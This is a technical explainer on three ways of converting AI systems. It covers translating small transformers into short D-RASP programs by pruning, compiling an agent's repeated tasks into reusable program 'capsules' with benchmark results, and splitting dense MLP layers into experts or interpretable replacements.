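The translation relies on the fact that each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total. At the start, the vector at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and $E$ and $P$ are learned matrices. A head multiplies this vector by one matrix, $Q$, to get a query and by another, $K$, to get a key. The attention score between positions $i$ and $s$ is therefore a product of two sums, which expands into four terms:

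$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K (E t_s + P p_s) = t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s + \dots$$

Each term becomes one `select` line. The first compares tokens with tokens, and the other three involve positions. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so its entries show, for example, how strongly a 4 attends to a 9. The entries of $Q$ and $K$ have no such meaning on their own. The same expansion works in later layers, with more terms.

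Layer normalisation gets in the way of this. Transformers use it to keep the size of their vectors under control:

$$\frac{x - \bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Because $\sigma^2$ depends on the whole vector, the result is no longer a sum of separate contributions. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace the division, which turns the formula into $(x - \bar x)\gamma' + \beta$. They prove that if this substitution changes nothing, some D-RASP program gives exactly the same output as the transformer on every input, and they show how to construct it from the weights.

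The substitution usually changes the model's outputs, so the researchers train the constants to keep the outputs as close as possible to the originals and then measure the remaining difference. They cite earlier work that removed this kind of normalisation from trained language models with little loss. In their own experiments on small models, the substitution worked in some cases and failed badly in others.

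### From 16,201,616 lines to three

The exact program is usually far too long to read. One of Huang and colleagues' networks, which finds the most frequent character in a string, has four layers with four heads each, and its program has 16,201,616 lines. The program starts with 2 variables. In each layer, every head makes a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the total by five, and the MLP layer then doubles it because each input gets a separate operation. The last layer therefore starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of them, or 4 million lines per head. These lines make up almost all of the program. The translation of a network with only one layer has 56 lines.

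To find out which lines matter, the researchers intervene in the network. They replace the signal along one connection with a constant, so that it no longer carries any information about the input, and see whether the output changes. Testing every combination of connections would take too long, so they train an adjustable gate on each connection, together with the constants, to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of connections kept})$$

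A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter and less accurate program. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, the method first prunes connections between whole heads and layers, then expands what remains into finer paths and prunes again. Finally, where possible, it replaces the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position".

A program counts as a success if its match accuracy, which requires agreement at every output position, is at least 90%. The researchers keep the shortest program that passes. For the most frequent character, it has three lines:

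```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean that nothing is selected, so every position gets the same weight and `a1` holds each character's share of the string. For "abaca", ignoring the markers the model adds to each string, the shares are 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for b and c. The second line uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, so the most frequent character always has the highest probability.

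The one-layer network gave the same three lines. The extra layers in the larger network add millions of possible paths, but the task requires hardly any of them. MIPS failed on this task because shares are continuous quantities, which D-RASP variables can hold.

### Copying and counting

Another program copies a list of numbers with no repeats, using two attention steps. The first labels each position with the number before it. The second finds the position whose label equals the current number and outputs the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just output 23, the program finds the position labelled 23 and outputs 6. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, which they call an induction head, in language models, but here the pruning produced it automatically.

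The program also shows why repeated numbers cause trouble. If 23 appears twice, two positions carry the same label, and the second step mixes the numbers found at both. Huang and colleagues' network for copying strings with many repeats did not work on long inputs, and they could not recover a program from it.

The program for nested brackets up to four deep uses a less obvious method. The network has to tell which symbols may come next, which depends on how many brackets are still open. Averaging gives shares rather than counts, so the program compares the brackets' shares with that of the marker at the start of the string. The marker appears exactly once, so its share represents one token. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. After four opening brackets, the marker's share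 is 1/5 and the opening brackets' share is 4/5, which is exactly four times as large, so the program rules out a fifth.

### Which networks could be converted

Theorists had predicted that transformers trained on short inputs would keep working on longer ones, an ability called length generalisation, if a short RASP program can do the task. Such a program applies the same rule at every length, whereas a network that relies on many special cases may have none for lengths it has never seen. Huang and colleagues could test whether networks that generalise contain such programs, and not only whether the programs can be written.

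They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of 51 to 150, and tried to convert the network that generalised best on each task. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting and counting. Others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule such as "an even number of 1s".

| Type of task | Programs recovered when the network generalised | Programs recovered when it did not |
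|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal language | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Networks trained on the same task also differed in whether they could be converted into programs, so task difficulty does not fully explain the difference. Two two-layer networks learned to reverse short lists perfectly, but one reversed 99% of the longest lists correctly and the other none. Only the first could be converted. A copying network saved late in its training got 99.9% of short lists and 81% of the longest right, but could not be converted. When training had finished, it copied 99% of the longest lists correctly and could be converted.

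The conversion failed for five formal languages on which the network generalised, each time because of layer normalisation. One was the language of brackets nested up to three deep. Programs for depths of two, four and twelve all passed, so there is little reason to think depth three needs a more complicated rule. More likely, this network happened to use the normalisation for part of its calculation. A failed conversion therefore does not prove that a network has no simple method.

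When the researchers trained ten networks per algorithmic task from different random starting weights, the link with generalisation held up well but not perfectly:

| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks converted | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying without repeats | 7 | 7 | 3 |
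| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Networks with different starting weights often led to the same program, which is reassuring. If pruning only produced some program that fitted the outputs, we might expect more variety, at least on tasks with several possible methods.

### Is the link partly built into the test?

A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens. If the network does not generalise to longer inputs, the program also has to reproduce its errors on them. If those errors are erratic, no short program can reproduce them, even if the network uses a simple method on the short inputs where it works.

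Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. They repeated the first stage of the conversion using only inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three networks now passed and three still failed. So the choice of test inputs explains some of the failures, but some networks seem to use a complicated method even for short inputs. Six networks are too few to tell which is more common.

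The tasks also came largely from earlier research on length generalisation, which had already identified short RASP programs for many of them. The experiments are good evidence that a network can learn such a program when one exists, but they cannot show how often what larger networks learn can be written as a short program.

### What a 90% match leaves open

With a match accuracy of 90%, the program and the network may differ on one input in ten. Huang and colleagues chose this threshold by common sense, and their final programs averaged 95%. The programs also got the task right about 95% of the time, while most of the networks were right on at least 98% of even the longest inputs. So in much of the remaining disagreement, the network must have been right and the program wrong. The program explains the network's main method but omits something the network uses to get the last few per cent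 of inputs right.

How serious this is depends on the task. When the task is to find the most frequent character, the network gives one answer per input, so a 90% match allows 10% of answers to differ. A sorted list of 75 numbers counts as a match only if all 75 agree, so a 90% match means that about 99.86% of the individual numbers agree, assuming disagreements are independent.

The comparison also covers only the most probable token, so the program may be much more or less confident than the network. Because the test inputs are random, rare inputs, like the lists of consecutive integers that exposed a weakness in Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks, would hardly affect the score. Anyone using the program to guarantee the network's safety would need to check such inputs separately. The theorem doesn't help, because it covers the program before pruning.

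A low line count can also make a program look simpler than it is. One `select` line in the sorting program has a matrix covering 150 possible numbers, with at least 22,500 entries. The pattern is easy to see in a picture, but the entries are still learned values. Across all the published programs, the researchers could replace only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations with simple ones from their library. They interpreted the rest by looking at the matrices or trying sample inputs.

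Some of the program's MLP operations do not come from the original network. To give each operation a single input, the researchers trained new small networks to reproduce the effect of the old ones. This makes the program easier to read, and match accuracy stayed about the same on average. But it brings the method closer to the first route, since part of the final program is fitted to behaviour. Comparing outputs does not show whether the program and the network share the same internal steps, which takes a different kind of test.

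All the networks in the experiments were small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single task. They used an older way of encoding positions that most current language models no longer use.

### Do large models learn programs too?

Some interpretability researchers suspect that deep learning works so well because training is, in effect, a search for short programs that explain the data. A well-known example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get new sums right. In 2023, Nanda and others analysed a network of this kind and found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. This method is general and takes far less space than a list of all the answers.

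Huang and colleagues report results that fit this idea, but they doubt that a short program could replace a whole language model. Such a model has to learn grammar and an enormous number of facts about the world, and a list of unrelated facts cannot be compressed into a rule. They think it more plausible that a language model contains many small programs for particular tasks.

Fully explaining large models is no longer the main goal at two leading laboratories. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Anthropic's team had long aimed to describe all of a model's mechanisms, but this has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now favours work that can improve safety within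 about 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers more urgently need tools that detect what a model is doing internally. They also need to investigate cases where models have misbehaved. A partial explanation available now may be more useful for these purposes than a complete one that might take many years.

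Cammarata is more hopeful about the original goal, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In one famous image network, single neurons seemed to combine unrelated concepts, as many had believed networks do. Cammarata attributes much of this to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

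Even if this is right, someone who knows what each neuron responds to would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer, write that down as a program short enough to read, and check it against the model. Induction heads may be the best starting point, since they occur in real language models and work the same way as the program that copies lists. Huang and colleagues suggest looking for other programs of this kind, one task at a time.

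## An AI agent's repeated task compiled into programs

Researchers have recovered whole programs only from small networks. When a large model does the same task repeatedly, they can instead record what it does and turn the record into code, without looking at the weights. The code then takes over the parts of the task that don't need the model.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, compile an agent's repeated task into programs. An agent is a language model that works through tools such as a command line. The model writes a command, a program called a harness runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. Each call to the model includes everything that has happened so far, so the tokens add up quickly. In their main experiment, a request took a median of 14 calls, and many calls only composed a command or copied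 a value from one output into the next.

The agents in these experiments also follow skills, which are folders of written instructions for one type of job, often with scripts and reference files. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 combinations of model and harness, skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. But the agent has to read the skill and work out how to apply it every time, even if it has done the same job before.

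### Compiling before the first run

The simplest idea is to have the model read the skill and the request and write programs in advance. Ni and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, which cover eight fields, including finance and software engineering. Each task has automatic tests that give a score between 0 and 1, called the reward.

Compiling the repeated task into programs used more tokens than it saved. On the 84 tasks without a timeout, runs with the programs used 0.71 times as many tokens as ordinary runs (geometric mean), but 1.24 times as many when the tokens spent writing the programs were included. On 32 tasks a program visibly failed and the model had to recover, which raised the figure to 1.34. On 10 others a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error, and nine of those tasks scored zero.

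The model had been guessing at things it could only learn by doing the task, such as which software packages were available. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem when agents wrote their own skills before starting. Those agents passed 8 to 12 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with no skills, partly because some of the instructions were wrong but written with confidence.

### From a recorded run to a capsule

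Ni and colleagues therefore built SkillCache, which waits until the agent has done the task once:

1. **Record.** The agent handles the request in the ordinary way. The system saves its commands, their outputs and its messages.
2. **Compile.** The same model, in a separate session, turns the record into a capsule, which is a plan made of programs and written steps. It drops failed attempts, reuses the code that worked and joins neighbouring mechanical steps into one program. Steps that need judgment stay as written instructions. Values that depend on the request, such as file names, become inputs.
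3. **Replay.** The system checks that every program gets its inputs from somewhere and that its code is well formed. It then runs all the programs in a fresh sandbox, an isolated copy of the task's environment, and fills in the model's decisions from the record. If a program fails, the compiler sees the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all. After that the system settles for a written procedure with no programs.
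4. **Reuse.** On later requests, an executor runs the programs in order and passes values between them. It returns control to the model when it reaches a written step, needs a value or cannot get a program to work.

The design borrows from just-in-time compilers, which speed up ordinary software by recording a frequently used path and generating fast code for it. The fast code contains guards that test whether its assumptions still hold, and if a guard fails, the slower general version runs instead. SkillCache uses the model as the slower version. If a program fails twice, runs out of time or leaves out an output, the model does that step and the executor continues with the rest of the plan. The model had to step in this way in 11 of the 481 reuses with complete records.

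### Changing one number in a slide

One SkillsBench task starts with a PowerPoint slide that contains an Excel table of exchange rates and a text box with one updated rate. Suppose the text box gives the new rate from euros to dollars as 1.10. The agent has to change that number in the table and leave everything else alone, including the cells that hold formulas. The capsule that Claude Opus 4.8 compiled for this task has four programs and one written step, and a new request goes through it like this:

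1. The model reads the capsule's description, decides that it fits, and starts the executor with the path of the presentation and a working folder.
2. The first program unpacks the presentation and lists the slide's text and the contents of the table.
3. The executor hands the written step to the model, which finds the new rate in the text and picks the cell in the euro row and the dollar column.
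4. The model sends back the cell, the number 1.10 and a path for the finished file. The second program writes the number and recalculates the formulas. It stops with an error if the chosen cell holds a formula.
5. The third program repacks the presentation, and the fourth reopens it and confirms that the cell holds 1.10.

The only real decision left to the model is which number goes in which cell. If the recalculation crashed, the executor would give the model the instruction for that step, the error message and the location of the program's code. The model would make the change with its usual tools, and the executor would then continue with the repacking.

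### Results on 87 tasks

In the main experiment, the agent did each task once, the system compiled the run, and the agent then handled the same request again with the capsule. These are averages per task over three repetitions of the whole process:

| | Sonnet 4.6, first run | Sonnet 4.6, capsule | Opus 4.8, first run | Opus 4.8, capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,313,000 | 247,000 | 1,063,000 | 273,000 |
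| Cost | $0.90 | $0.17 | $1.21 | $0.30 |
| Seconds | 372 | 103 | 373 | 113 |
| Reward | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.692 | 0.690 |

The capsules reduced token use by 81% with Sonnet and 74% with Opus, and the differences in reward were within the variation between repetitions. Part of this reduction comes just from having a record, since the agents used 54% and 49% fewer tokens when Ni and colleagues pasted the raw record of the first run into the prompt. Capsules cut the remaining tokens by about half. They worked best when programs covered the whole plan, which reduced the average number of model calls with Sonnet from 19 to 3.

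Comparable reward means that the agent does about as well with the capsule as without it, and Sonnet's first runs averaged only 0.54. SkillCache gets no signal of whether a run succeeded, so it compiles failures too. Sonnet scored zero on its first run of a task that involved building an economic model from downloaded data for Georgia. On reuse, the first program could not open the file it had downloaded, and Sonnet had to do three steps itself. The agent made 104 calls instead of 53 and scored zero again.

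### When the request changes

A capsule could do well on a repeated request just by storing the old answer. To test for this, Ni and colleagues made 66 altered requests from 24 of the tasks and compared agents that had only the skill with agents that also had the capsule.

| Change | Sonnet reward, skill only → capsule | Sonnet tokens saved | Opus reward, skill only → capsule | Opus tokens saved |
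|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data or parameter | 0.81 → 0.83 | 82% | 0.88 → 0.93 | 72% |
| Renamed files | 0.81 → 0.88 | 74% | 0.95 → 1.00 | 70% |
| Reworded request | 0.81 → 0.96 | 87% | 0.92 → 1.00 | 74% |

The first row matters most because the researchers had confirmed that the old answer fails on those requests. Most capsules had evidently kept the method, but three of Sonnet's gave wrong answers because their code contained a hard-coded value from the original request.

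All 24 tasks had succeeded on the first run, so the table doesn't cover capsules compiled from failures. The agents also always received the right capsule. Choosing one from a large collection can go wrong. In *PreAct*, Li (2026) tested a similar system for agents that click and type on a screen. Given programs from six desktop tasks, the system solved 56% of 30 unfamiliar tasks, compared with 67% in a single pass without stored programs. It sometimes picked a program made for a different application.

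### One model's capsules in another model

A capsule is a set of files, so a different model can use it. Ni and colleagues gave Opus's capsules to three weaker open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models' rewards rose by 16 to 25 percentage points and their token use fell by 72–81%, with no additional training. Kimi-K3's reward, for example, rose from 0.518 to 0.678, close to the 0.690 that Opus scored with the same capsules.

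These tests repeated the original requests, so the programs could handle most of each task whichever model the agent used. The altered requests are a harder test. On those with new data or parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 with the skill alone and 0.87 with Opus's capsules. Capsule quality seems to limit performance. With Sonnet's capsules, the same model scored only 0.553 on the original tasks, about the same as Sonnet. Each open-weight model did worse with Opus's capsules than without them on 7 to 11 of the 87 tasks.

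### The break-even number of reuses

Let $k$ be the cost of compiling, $m_0$ the cost of an ordinary run and $m$ the cost of a run with the capsule. Over $N$ reuses, the capsule is cheaper if

$$k + Nm < Nm_0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad N > \frac{k}{m_0 - m}$$

The recorded run doesn't appear in the formula because the user needed its result anyway.

Compiling all 87 tasks with Sonnet cost \$67, and reusing each capsule once saved \$64, so the break-even point is just over one reuse. With Opus, compiling cost \$116 and reusing each capsule once saved \$79, so the break-even point is about 1.5 reuses. Reusing every capsule twice would repay the total with either model. But the break-even point varies by task, and the median for Opus was 2.2, so half of its capsules would need at least three reuses to repay their own cost.

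Compilation saves tokens sooner than it saves money. Compiling and the first reuse together took 45% fewer tokens than one ordinary run with Sonnet, and 16% fewer with Opus. The savings in money probably come later because about 95% of the tokens in an ordinary run are repeated text, which the provider charges at a tenth of the normal input price, so avoiding them saves relatively little.

Short tasks need many more reuses to break even. In *Compiled AI* (2026), generating the code took 9,600 tokens, and each direct call it replaced took 552. The finished code used no tokens, so it breaks even after 9,600/552, or about 17 uses. Programs never break even if a run with them uses more tokens than an ordinary run, which was the case for 30 of the 84 tasks in the experiment without recorded runs.

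### What replay misses

Replay checks that the programs run in the task's environment and return all the outputs they should, but not whether those outputs are right. The 10 silent errors in the first experiment came from programs that had not gone through replay, but replay would not have stopped them, because it doesn't count a wrong answer as a failure. Its main measured benefit was lower token use. Where replay had changed the final capsule, the new version used 59% fewer tokens with Sonnet and 36% fewer with Opus. Reward rose by only 3 to 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

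A capsule can include its own final check, but that check may be weak. In the slide example, the fourth program confirms that the chosen cell holds the chosen number. The model chose both, so the check would pass even if the model had picked the wrong cell. The program should also confirm that the formulas are still formulas, but its code only lists and counts them, with no earlier count for comparison. A just-in-time compiler's guards are stricter because they test the assumptions that make the fast code correct.

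### Stronger tests

SkillCache could be improved with almost no extra work by comparing each program's outputs during replay with those from the recorded run, which it already stores. Some differences would be harmless, such as a new timestamp. The comparison would catch programs that depart from the recorded run, but not mistakes in the run itself.

Catching those takes an independent judge. Li's system resets the environment, runs each new program from the start, and keeps it only if the benchmark's own evaluator confirms that the task is done. With this check off, Li found five programs that ran to the last step and left the task undone. One filled in a contact form and pressed Save, but no contact appeared. The check made a clear difference to how many tasks the system solved the second time round:

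| Platform | Tasks | Change with the check | Change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Desktop | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Website | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

On the website, the check rejected about 83% of the programs, often leaving the system with nothing to run. When Li had the ordinary agent take over in those cases, the loss fell from 4.0 tasks to 1.0.

The check took 1.6 times as long as the original run on the phone and 2.2 times as long on the desktop, so it saves time overall only after at least two or three reuses. The check also needs an evaluator, which most users don't have, so Ni and colleagues deliberately did without one. Rerunning a program outside a sandbox is also risky if it sends a message or charges a card.

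Hard-coded values show up only when the request changes. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) used records of three requests for money through the payment app Venmo, building a workflow from two and testing it on the third. Across all three combinations, it passed 15 of 21 tests. All six failures came from one request, where the person who owed the money was not in the user's Venmo friend list. The agent had never looked in the phone's contacts in the other two runs, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. For another task, the system refused to produce a workflow because the records did not show whether the agent should add songs to a playlist or remove them. Stopping and refusing are both sensible ways to fail, but the test covers a single task and the researchers wrote part of the workflow by hand.

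None of these tests measures how closely the programs match the agent they replace. To measure that, researchers would have to give both the same new requests and compare the results. Comparing their actions would be less useful, since the capsule is designed to skip most of the agent's actions. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler for written procedures that includes a similar check. A language model generates test cases, simulates the original and compiled versions on each, and looks for differences. Without this and the compiler's other checks for faithfulness, agents solved 16 percentage points fewer problems. But neither version is actually run in this check, and the model could misinterpret both in the same way.

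Real runs would avoid this, but one run of each version would not be enough, because an agent can give different answers to the same request. Sonnet's average reward on the 87 tasks was 0.549, 0.565 and 0.499 in three sets of ordinary runs. If two ordinary runs agreed on 80% of requests, 80% would also be the highest agreement to expect between the agent and its capsule. Ni and colleagues ran both versions three times on their altered requests, but they published average rewards, which do not show whether the two versions gave the same answers.

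## A dense layer divided into experts

Researchers can convert a model by dividing the weights of each MLP layer into experts, whereas compiling an agent's task into programs leaves the model unchanged. Some do this to save computation, since the model can then skip most of each layer on each token, and others do it to get parts that are simple enough to understand.

### Four neurons in two groups

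An MLP layer is made of neurons. From the token's vector $x$, neuron $j$ computes a single number, its activation $a_j(x)$, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $v_j$ to the layer's output. The output is therefore a sum, and we can group its terms however we like. If we divide the neurons into groups $G_1, \dots, G_n$, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \, \sum_{j \in G_i} a_j(x)\, v_j$$

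Each inner sum is a small MLP that can serve as an expert. The equation holds for every input and every grouping, so dividing the layer doesn't change its output unless the model skips some of the groups.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and its output is two numbers. The table shows what each neuron adds to the output for three made-up inputs:

| Neuron | Group | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
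| 1 | A | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | A | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | B | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | B | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |
| Output | | (2, 2) | (1, 4) | (2, 6) |

The model can skip group B for input 1 and group A for input 2 without changing the output. If we had paired neuron 1 with 3 and neuron 2 with 4, it would need both groups every time. Input 3 needs both groups even with the better pairing, and running only group B would give (0, 6) instead of (2, 6). A good conversion therefore needs groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and a router that can pick the right groups before the model has computed any activations.

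### MoEfication

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, converted T5, a family of language models with ReLU neurons, whose activations are exactly zero most of the time. In a version with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. The conversion has three steps:

1. Record which neurons are active together on the training data, and divide each layer into groups of 32 that often fire together. Clustering the neurons by their input weights works about as well.
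2. Train a small router for each layer to predict the total activation in each group from the token's vector.
3. On each token, run only the groups with the highest predictions and add up their outputs.

The original weights stay the same. These are the accuracies of the 700-million-parameter model with 20% of its neurons active, on tests of sentiment, inference between sentences, and reading comprehension:

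| Groups | Router | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Active together | Trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Active together | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |

The ideal router picks groups using the activations themselves, so it could not save any computation in practice. It recovers most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the remaining errors come mainly from the trained router picking the wrong groups.

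Several models kept over 95% of their original performance while using only 10–30% of their MLP parameters, and larger models needed a smaller share. With 25% of the neurons active, the model ran twice as fast on a CPU but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. The method does not speed up attention or reduce memory use. Zhang and colleagues measured only task scores, not agreement with the original model.

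### Learning the groups and the router together

Most current language models have smoother neurons whose activations are rarely exactly zero, so skipping a group nearly always loses part of the layer's output. Zhang and colleagues could convert BERT only after replacing its smooth neurons with ReLU neurons and training it further. Later methods try to lose less by choosing the groups differently. CMoE clusters neurons that are active on the same tokens, and *ExpertWeaver* (2026) groups neurons by the activation patterns of their gates, without any training.

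Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *DOT-MoE*, argue against grouping neurons by their activations, because a very active neuron may have small output weights and barely affect the result. Their method learns the groups from how they affect the model's predictions. It trains the router at the same time, because the best groups depend on the router and vice versa.

They treat the grouping as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move goods to destinations with limited room. Each neuron is one unit of goods, and each expert has room for exactly 128. The method works like this:

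1. Give every pair of neuron and expert a score, random at first, and exponentiate the scores.
2. Rescale the scores so that each neuron's shares add up to 1, then so that each expert's shares add up to its capacity. Repeat this 50 times.
3. Go through the shares from largest to smallest, assigning each neuron to an expert that still has room.
4. Run the model with these experts, compare its predictions with the original's using KL divergence, and adjust the scores and the router. The training also rewards correct prediction of the next token and even use of the experts.

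Suppose there are four neurons and two experts with room for two neurons each:

| Neuron | Exponentiated score, A | Exponentiated score, B | Share, A | Share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Neuron 3 has a higher score for expert A than for expert B, but A has only two places and neurons 1 and 2 take priority, so neuron 3 goes to B.

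A small change in the scores usually leaves the assignment in step 3 unchanged, so it provides no signal for training. The method therefore uses the assigned groups to compute the model's output and the fractional shares to calculate the training adjustments. The model's own weights stay frozen. Converting Llama 3 8B took less than three hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

### How much accuracy survives

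Bamba and colleagues tested models with 25% of their MLP neurons active on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns show the average scores after further training of the converted models on 1.2 billion tokens:

| Model | Original | CMoE | DOT-MoE | CMoE, trained further | DOT-MoE, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.6 | 44.5 | 61.5 | 51.7 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 41.8 | 59.8 | 64.7 | 67.8 |
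| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.6 | 40.3 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 67.2 |

Guessing would score about 37.5, since half of the sets offer two options and the others usually offer four. CMoE scored close to this level before further training. DOT-MoE kept 80% of Llama 2's score, but only about 61% of its margin over guessing.

Further training closed most of the gap between the methods on the two newer models, leaving about 3 points. The gap on Llama 2 is much larger, but Bamba and colleagues took the CMoE figure from that method's own publication instead of running it. They also checked whether DOT-MoE does better only because it uses more experts. When both methods used eight experts per layer, DOT-MoE still led by 2.3 points on Llama 3 and 3.6 on Qwen2.5. So the learned groups help, but on these models their main advantage is that the converted model works reasonably well before any further training.

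The paper's main result is that the converted model keeps 90% of the original performance with 50% fewer active parameters. This seems to refer to Qwen2.5 with half of its MLP neurons active, which scored 72.3. Across the whole model, the number of parameters used on each token falls by only 38%, from 7.62 billion to 4.76 billion, because the conversion leaves attention and the vocabulary tables unchanged.

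In *Spectral-MoE*, Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe (2026) wrote their own version of DOT-MoE because they could not find public code for it. Its averages were 1.3 to 5.7 points below the published ones. They then improved it by letting each token use more experts in some layers and fewer in others, while keeping the total the same for every token. On Llama 2 with 25% of the MLP active, this lowered perplexity from 11.61 to 10.57. A fixed allocation lowered it only to 11.50, so most of the gain came from adapting the allocation to each token.

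Their results for Llama 2 also show how the loss grows as the model skips more:

| Share of MLP active | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (original) | 5.47 | 76.6 |
| 50% | 7.35 | 69.9 |
| 25% | 10.57 | 62.8 |
| 12.5% | 14.87 | 55.1 |

Even with half of the layer active, perplexity is about a third higher than in the original.

These methods choose groups for speed, and the groups need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Bamba and colleagues plotted the outputs of one layer's experts and found a separate cluster for each expert, which they interpret as specialisation. But each expert has its own weights, so the outputs of randomly chosen groups might well form separate clusters too.

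### Transcoders

Researchers who want to read a layer usually begin with its neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and the usual remedy is to train a more readable replacement for the layer. A transcoder is a much wider MLP that learns to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input, with only a few neurons active on each token:

$$y \approx \sum_{h} z_h\, d_h, \qquad z = \text{Top-}K(Ex)$$

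Here $E$ is a learned matrix, and Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The neurons of a transcoder are called features. In GPT-2 small, the original layer has 3,072 neurons, while a typical transcoder has 24,576 features, of which perhaps 32 are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so that a person can tell what the layer does on a token by reading the short list of active features.

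The drawback is lower accuracy. Each feature can only add a multiple of its own fixed vector $d_h$, so the output on any one token is a combination of 32 fixed vectors. The real layer's output combines thousands of vectors in a 768-dimensional space, so 32 vectors can only approximate it.

### Tens of thousands of linear experts

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, proposed a replacement called the Mixture of Decoders, which activates a few matrices instead of a few vectors. It first computes a full set of hidden activations $z$, as many as in the original layer. A router then gives weights $g_n$ to $K$ experts and zero to the rest, and each active expert applies its own matrix $W_n$ to the whole of $z$:

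$$y = \sum_n g_n\, W_n^\top z$$

Their version for GPT-2 small has 21,490 experts in one layer. With a separate matrix for each, the layer would need about 51 billion parameters, some 400 times as many as the whole model. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by building every expert from one shared matrix $D$ and a short list of numbers $c_n$:

$$W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

Multiplying by $\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$ scales each column of $D$ by one number from the list. Each column produces one of the layer's 768 output numbers, so an expert needs only 768 parameters of its own. The layer also becomes easy to compute:

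$$y = \Big(\sum_n g_n c_n\Big) \odot (D^\top z)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. If the shared part $D^\top z$ is (3, 2) and the weighted lists of the active experts add up to (1, 3), the output is (3, 6).

This saving does not reduce the number of independent directions in which an expert's output can point, which is called the rank of its matrix. Scaling a column by a nonzero number can be undone by division, so every expert whose list contains no zeros has the same rank as $D$. In the trained layers, the experts had on average 99% of the highest possible rank.

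Full rank explains only part of the layer's accuracy. When Oldfield and colleagues used experts of lower rank, the model's predictions became clearly worse but were still far better than with transcoders. Another likely reason is that every expert uses the full hidden vector $z$, while a transcoder sets all but $K$ of its hidden activations to zero.

### Tests on four language models

Oldfield and colleagues replaced MLP layers in four models, with about the same number of parameters for a Mixture of Decoders as for a transcoder:

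| Model | Experts | Transcoder features | Parameters in the new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21,490 | 24,576 | 38 million |
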